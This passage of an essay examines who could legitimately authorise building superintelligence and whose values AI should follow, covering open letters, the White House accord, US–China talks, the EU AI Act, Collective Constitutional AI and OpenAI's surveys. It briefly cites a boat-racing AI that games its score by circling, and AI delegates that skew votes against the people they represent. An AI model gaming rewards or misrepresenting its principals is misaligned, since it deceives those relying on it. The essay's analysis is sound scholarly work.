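| White House accord | The US president and six companies | American voters and the companies' boards | Other countries and other companies |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | American voters and China's Communist Party | Nearly four-fifths of humanity |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | The European Parliament and member governments | European voters and courts | People outside the EU |
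| UN panel and Global Dialogue | The UN General Assembly | Member governments | People whose governments do not represent them |

### "Strong public buy-in"

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute complained that companies were pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

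The first signatories of an open letter urging an end to the pursuit of superintelligence included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). When more than 50,000 people had signed, the Center for AI Safety described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Their variety is good evidence that the worry is not confined to one political camp. But they were only about one in 160,000 people worldwide, and none had the authority to sign for anyone else.

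Their second condition, strong public buy-in, comes close to the argument against developers, because it would require public approval even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe. But the statement does not define "public" or "strong", so a narrow majority in one country might be enough, or it might take large majorities in most countries. "Buy-in" is also weaker than authorisation. People can come to accept a project after years of advertising without anyone having asked them to decide, and nobody could remove the developers if they later changed their minds.

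The institute published a poll of Americans with the statement. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a post that reproduces the text, led to a discussion that quotes the main results. Five per cent supported fast, unregulated development, and 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (thezvi) presents the 64 per cent as agreeing with the statement itself. That overstates the result a little, since people can want proof of safety without also wanting a public decision.

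A campaigning organisation commissioned the poll, and few people are likely to choose an option described as "unregulated". Different wording could easily move the figures by ten points or more. Even so, 64 to 5 is a wide margin, and it is hard to read as strong public support for the current approach. The poll cannot show what the rest of the world wants. But if developers need authorisation, they must show that they have it, and the poll suggests that they do not have it even in their largest home country.

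### The people who build it

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories, all at companies building the most advanced models, in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they were not asking for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

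These employees know more than almost anyone about what the companies are doing, so their letter is valuable testimony, but it gives them no authority to decide how much risk others should accept. They do have a power most people lack, because a company cannot build superintelligence if enough of its researchers refuse to work on it. But they asked one government for help and did not threaten to stop working.

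Amodei published his first essay that September and proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei writes that "society must have a say" in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would allow more time for public debate.

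Altman quickly made the same promise about evaluators. Later that month the two men briefed the UN Security Council. The Council's rules let it invite outsiders to supply information, but the invitation did not make the two men representatives of humanity, and the governments listening remained free to ignore them.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because a government can punish the bank. The evaluators also depend on the companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture for this work and is paying it $1 billion over five years. Landemore and Tang add that the companies set the risk thresholds, so a favourable report would not reassure a rival, let alone a foreign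 government. Such evaluators can usefully tell the public what is happening inside a company, but the public cannot appoint or dismiss them.

The American Conservative also warns that strict rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors that could not afford to comply. This is a real danger and a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules. But it is a weak reason to have no rules, because the same objection would apply to aircraft safety rules.

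On 30 November 2026 Amodei went further and outlined a law whose provisions would include risk assessments, independent tests and government power to block models that failed them. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The proposed law answers part of the argument against developers, since an elected government could refuse permission. But Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he rules out the option his critics most want the public to be able to choose. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI permanently would offer Congress that choice.

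### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page text describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and set up a board committee to oversee all this. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories' view that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

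In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, a former official who negotiated agreements with companies for the US committee on foreign investment examines the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. The former official writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The pact's only firm commitment is to meet regularly and set standards.

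Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution". Constitutions usually give people rights against those who hold power, and often need approval from voters or their representatives. In this accord, the companies promised to supervise themselves, and Congress had no part in it. The president's signature connects the accord to an election, a connection Amodei's essays lack. But voters who dislike the arrangement can only replace the president, which would not change the companies' obligations, because the accord never bound them.

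### Washington and Beijing

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese government called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

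The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that he said AI systems should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, Xi spoke of working together to keep AI under human control. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

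These talks could prevent an accidental war, and the two governments have more power over advanced AI than any others. Both can claim to have authorised their own negotiators. But the agreements they have announced cover how to test AI, use it and report accidents, not whether anyone should build superintelligence. Trump seemed to rule out a joint decision on that. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports.

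In July Xi said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. Talks between the two most powerful countries do little to address that complaint, because Kenyans and Brazilians would be exposed to the same superintelligence, and neither negotiating government is accountable to them.

### Brussels and the United Nations

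The European Union has gone further in law than either of them. Its AI Act covers *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

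The AI Act does well on authorisation and accountability within Europe, because an elected parliament and 27 governments approved it and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Its main weakness is that its duties mostly depend on a company placing its model on the European market. A company could train a dangerous model in California and use it only to design the next one, and the Commission would have little power to intervene. Amodei worries most about this kind of use. The Commission also answers to about 450 million people, fewer than 6 per cent of those at risk.

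The UN bodies include more countries but have less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which deals with military AI. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without recommending policies. The Assembly appointed them over American objections. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

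The panel could still be important, because scientific consensus is one of the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, and no company could credibly announce that consensus. An international group of experts might be able to, but its members would have to judge how much certainty is enough, which isn't a purely scientific question. The Dialogue gives poorer countries a place to object, but it has no vote on whether to build superintelligence, and the governments with the most advanced companies can ignore its conclusions.

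### Are elected governments enough?

There is a good case for leaving the decision to elected national governments. Their citizens authorise them and can remove them, and they have courts and inspectors to enforce a decision. Signatories, employees and chief executives have none of these. The Blaze also objects to any multinational authority over AI, because foreign governments might use it to restrict Americans' speech.

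The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich supports part of this case in *Against "Democratizing AI"*. He opposes the common demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. Participation takes a lot of time and money, and he doubts it is the right remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it. He would rather make the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic than ask the public to help decide about technology.

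Himmelreich's argument against broad participation in AI governance is persuasive for most uses of AI. A hospital can choose scheduling software without a citizens' assembly, and a well-run regulator would probably protect patients better. The argument is less convincing for superintelligence, because a decision to build something that might end human control is rare and important enough to justify the expense of consulting people. His preference for better public administration also counts against the current arrangement in the United States, where regulators cannot require a company to wait.

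Elected governments can also fail their own citizens. Casar told Politico that Democrats could not let "the AI money silence us", apparently meaning the industry's political funds for supporting candidates. The same briefing, posted on Rep. Lieu's website, reports that many senior Democrats privately preferred to wait until the next Congress, when they expected to control the House, to propose a law on advanced AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. The comparison fits Congress, but that slowness is at least as good a reason to slow the companies down as to let them go ahead without Congress.

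The more basic problem is that national elections authorise a government to decide only for its own nation. Amodei seems to accept this. When CBS asked whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would consider some joint oversight by "a combination of democratically elected governments", and worried that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a company could. He added that this would take years. He expects the dangers within months. Such oversight would also leave out everyone who lives under an unelected government.

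Landemore and Tang would add a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, as a witness all sides could believe. People chosen by lot couldn't check whether a company was keeping its promises, so trained inspectors would have to do that. But the assembly could judge whether the promises were adequate, including from the point of view of countries that have no AI companies. Like the world assemblies on climate and food, it could only advise.

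The United States could still restrain companies on its own territory without anyone else's consent. Restraint would hurt people abroad who hope for cures, and a foreign rival might use the time to catch up, but a later government could lift the restrictions, just as it could lift a ban on replying to aliens. Permission to build a system that nobody could switch off would be permanent, and no electorate has the right to grant it for all the others.

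## Whose values an AI should follow, and whether it may speak for people

Permission to build an AI system doesn't settle whose values the system should follow, just as a city can license a bus company without letting the company decide who may ride. A company that chose admirable values for its AI would still need permission to build one that might endanger everyone.

People who use a chatbot agree to do so, but its answers also affect people outside the conversation, who may have a complaint. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers of what people want from AI, gives the example of a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The answer could affect women who apply for the job, and they did not consent to the conversation.

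The number of users matters too. Suppose a billion people ask the same system about the issues in an election, and the slant of its usual answer changes one vote in a hundred. That would change ten million votes. Users who agreed to receive an answer did not agree to let a single company influence all the others.

### The developer, the user or the law

An AI's *principal* is the person or group whose wishes it should serve. Developers largely fill this role now, because they train the systems and write the rules. This makes it clear whom to blame, but customers can only choose whether to use the product, and job applicants screened by an AI don't have that choice.

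If the user were the principal, people could make their own choices, which seems right for requests that affect nobody else. But instructions are a poor guide even to what the user wants. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel recalls King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. He also describes an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which got a high score by going round in circles and never finished the race. An AI could try to work out what the user means, but that would not help the job applicants, because the manager means what he says.

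The law protects the applicants where it forbids sex discrimination, and legislatures can change it. However, laws differ between countries, and an AI that obeyed all of them would help dictatorships censor their critics. Gabriel, who works at the AI company DeepMind, denies that merely governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how people use AI there.

The other candidates are the public, which a company can consult by lottery or survey, and an idealised humanity, meaning people as they would be if they knew more.

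### Fair principles for people who disagree

Gabriel thinks designers should not look for the true moral theory and build it into AI. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People hold many reasonable moral beliefs that conflict.
2. Even someone who had found the true morality could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone.
3. An AI built on a single moral doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reject it.
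4. Imposing it would fail to treat those people as free and equal.
5. Designers should therefore look for principles that people with different morals can accept as fair.

Someone sure of their morality might object to the fourth step, since few people now think it was wrong to impose abolition on slaveholders. But people with terrible moral views are often just as sure, and a rule that let the confident impose their values would let them do it too.

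Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all found grounds for them. But rights against violence, which have the widest support, give an AI little guidance on most of what people ask it to do. Rights to food or health care would give more, but fewer people agree on them.

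Agreement can also be shallower than it looks. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy. Private industry had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in writing them. People who agree that AI should be "fair" may still disagree about whether that means unbiased procedures or a fair division of the benefits.

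Another way is to ask what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel expects them to choose safety and opportunities for human control, and perhaps a rule that AI must benefit the worst-off. As with other kinds of hypothetical consent, somebody has to decide what these imaginary people would say.

The last way is to let people discuss principles and vote on them. Gabriel thinks this could make the principles legitimate, because people would have actively endorsed them. But majorities can be inconsistent. Suppose three equal groups rank what an AI should do when someone asks about abortion:

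| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Give an opinion | Present both sides | Decline |
| B | Present both sides | Decline | Give an opinion |
| C | Decline | Give an opinion | Present both sides |

Two of the three groups prefer that the AI give an opinion rather than present both sides, two prefer that it present both sides rather than decline to answer, and two prefer that it decline rather than give an opinion. If people vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order can determine the winner. This is a reason to let the public control the agenda as well as the vote. Voting still has value, because people are not always so evenly divided, and an arbitrary choice among options with wide support is better than a choice by one company.

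### What people would want if they knew more

Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier majorities accepted serious injustices. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed an ambitious solution in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would go against his decision but follow what Yudkowsky calls his *volition*.

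Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act where these predicted wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would need less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the matter alone. Yudkowsky was unsure how many of these rules to build in, because he wanted the idealised public to be able to replace the whole procedure.

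Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to keep an AI's programmers from ruling the world. He calls them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and in *What I Think, If Not Why* he denies that they would directly give the AI their personal values.

The main objection is that people have not agreed to be overruled by predictions about what their wiser selves would want. Yudkowsky replies that the AI would shut down if these wiser selves rejected the idea. But that rejection would also be a prediction, and a living person's protest would only be one piece of evidence about what that person really wants.

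Yudkowsky accepts a version of this objection in ordinary life. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument about the boxes and still disagrees, his friends should respect that, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's volition better than Fred does. He thinks AI is different, because human beings are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering in one another's lives. A better predictor would make fewer mistakes, but it would still need people's permission, just as a doctor who knows for certain that her patient will agree to an operation tomorrow still has to ask him.

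The method would also leave the programmers with a lot of influence. Yudkowsky admits that they would choose the starting point, and that different starting points might lead to different results. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. The hunter-gatherer might come to care about the puzzle after enough education, but a different education might lead him to care about something else, and somebody would have to choose which education the AI imagined.

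As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted future and answer yes or no. Nobody would have authorised this judge either. He also worries that people from the past would have rejected a better future. An American from 1800, for example, might have vetoed the world of 2000 out of shock at interracial marriage. That is a good reason not to give today's people a permanent veto, but it isn't a reason to deny them any say. An AI that could predict what we would want if we knew more could usually tell us what we are missing and then let us choose.

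### The public constitution of 2023

Anthropic uses *Constitutional AI*, a method that trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let a group of Americans supply the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

The 1,002 participants matched the adult population of the United States in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on one another's statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant entries.

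To avoid simple majority rule, the researchers used software to divide participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then scored each statement:

consensus = share agreeing in one group × share agreeing in the other

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to pass. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.475 and fail, even with the support of nearly four-fifths of all participants.

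*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority that is large and united enough to form one of the two groups, but not someone who disagrees with both. It also doesn't protect people outside the United States, who had no vote.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution did about as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias in all nine categories of another test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

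However, its answers to political survey questions resembled American opinion slightly less, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think it declined to give opinions more often because the participants had asked for impartiality. People can evidently want an impartial representative, even one that doesn't resemble them.

The public could change the principles of an experimental model, but the researchers chose the question, wrote the first 21 statements, set the passing score and reworded the statements that passed. For example, they removed the suggestion that AI should report illegal activity because the model could not do this. Anthropic decided what to do with the results, and in 2024 it said it had added one principle from the experiment, about disability, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It is also unclear how much difference each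 principle makes, as *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained on such principles follows each one.

In 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The teams could develop methods and make suggestions, but OpenAI said the results would not bind it.

### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its public Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company compared the Model Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

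Without having read the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests that OpenAI had chosen, and explained the rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed with it most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

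The 80 per cent figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from what the Spec says.

OpenAI's researchers, and an AI system working separately, turned the disagreements into proposals. The company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Changes to the most important rules were the least likely to be adopted. OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

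In this trial the public could suggest changes to the Spec, but OpenAI made the final decision on all of them. Its reason for keeping control was that someone who judges a single political answer may not consider what would happen if a campaign used the same kind of answer to manipulate millions of voters. This justifies asking experts to look for such dangers, but OpenAI could have done that and still let an independent body decide.

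In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers released CoVal, a set of about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests, taken from the same survey. Some criteria came with the questionnaire and others came from participants, who could rate each one from −10 to 10. The full version preserves disagreements. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion is that the AI should avoid religious commentary and another is that it should explain the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each request, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

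They tested the criteria on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75 per cent of comparisons, presumably because individual differences partly cancel out in an average.

CoVal makes it easier for outsiders to check whether a model behaves as people want, but participants could not use it to change any model or rule, and OpenAI remains free to ignore the results. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* overstates what its work on collective alignment does when it describes it as a way to "help keep humanity in control", because only being able to answer a company's questions does not give people control over the company.

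### Simulated publics

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers have asked language models to answer in people's place. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 Americans. The model predicted their answers to a standard social survey about 85 per cent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers, the model would get about 68 per cent right.

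Models are worse at simulating a person's views when given only that person's age, sex or race. A 2025 study by Angelina Wang and colleagues found that models tended to describe members of a group as outsiders imagine them, and to understate the differences within it. A simulated poll could then get the average about right while making a divided community look unanimous.

The larger problem is that planetary decisions have few precedents. Nobody has ever replied to aliens, so a model has no data on how people's opinions change after a signal arrives. Its output would be a guess based on films, old polls and arguments on the internet.

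Even if a simulation reproduced people's answers perfectly, those people would not have authorised anyone to speak for them, and they couldn't object to an answer given in their name unless someone showed it to them. A government could reasonably use a simulation to find confusing questions before a real survey, but it should not use one to claim that people have agreed to anything.

### AI delegates

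A delegate is different because you appoint it yourself. You might tell an AI assistant what you care about, let it study a hundred proposals, and have it vote or negotiate for you. This could help people who have no time to follow politics, and they could dismiss a delegate that voted badly.

Authorisation would have to be specific. If you ask an assistant to get you a cheaper phone contract, you haven't allowed it to trade away your privacy, let alone accept a small chance of human extinction. Accountability would also require the delegate to keep a record you can understand. If it votes so often that you never check the record, you are in much the same position as someone whose member of parliament never publishes one.

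The delegate would also answer to someone other than the user. OpenAI's rules rank the company's own platform rules near the top and the user's wishes further down. You would hesitate to hire a lawyer who had to put another client's instructions first, especially if that client stood to profit from the result.

AI delegates built on the same model could make the same mistakes. Suppose 52 per cent of people oppose sending a message to the stars and 48 per cent support it. If delegates misread 15 per cent of the people on each side, the opponents still win, with 51.4 per cent of the votes. But if the model is biased towards sending the message, so that delegates misread 15 per cent of opponents and only 5 per cent of supporters, opposition falls to 46.6 per cent and the message is sent. The result would go against the majority, even though nearly everyone could be satisfied with their own delegate.

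An AI delegate would be safer if it only recommended a vote and explained why, leaving the person to cast it. This would be less convenient, but few planetary decisions come up so often that people need a machine to make them.

### An AI as humanity's envoy

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy once suggested, "just for fun", that our "AI representatives" might travel to the stars instead of us, as Government Technology's *Would AI make a good ambassador for Earth in space?* reports. Franck Marchis of the SETI Institute and Ignacio López-Francos, an engineer at a NASA research centre, propose in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations* that we transmit a language model that aliens could run on their own computers. The aliens could then ask it questions about us without waiting years for each reply.

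The time needed to send the model is

transmission time = size of the file in bits ÷ bits sent per second

Marchis and López-Francos think current technology could send about 100 bits per second between stars. At that rate, sending a 130-gigabyte model would take about 330 years. They suggest compressing it to a few gigabytes. Sending five gigabytes would take about 13 years, and the signal would need a little over four more years to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system.

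The aliens would still have to recognise the signal as a program and run it. Chorost (2024) makes a similar suggestion in *The Visitor from Planet X* and admits that it assumes aliens have computers. In the novel that gave him the idea, a visitor from space takes sides in a human conflict. Chorost compares this to a modern American taking sides in the Wars of the Roses. A model sent from Earth could have the same trouble if several alien factions asked it for help.

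Marchis and López-Francos want researchers, philosophers, historians and other experts to determine the model's content, personality and tone, so that it represents "humanity at large". These experts would have a role like the Voyager committee's, with more members and a much more powerful message, but nobody has authorised them to choose a personality for humanity. They could try to make the model resemble humanity by including many languages and points of view, but it would still reflect what people had written down, and it would be out of date before it arrived.

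Accountability is an even bigger problem. Anyone on Earth can look through the pictures on the Voyager record and object to them, but nobody could read every answer a language model sent to aliens might give. The aliens could question it for centuries, make copies, and try different approaches until its answers revealed something its makers had wanted to leave out. If those answers included promises, the aliens might not know that the model had no authority to make them. People on Earth could not correct the model or switch it off.

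The paper acknowledges that unfriendly aliens could misuse the information. It also suggests a slower alternative, putting a small computer with a language model on every space mission. Each would be a time capsule like the Voyager record, and if anyone found it, that would probably be in the distant future. This is much less risky, though its makers would still have to justify calling it the voice of humanity.

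Sending a model by radio or laser would at least give people longer to object than the three-minute Arecibo message did. If it took 13 years, a government could stop it halfway and leave the aliens with an incomplete file, though the first few minutes might already have shown them where Earth is.
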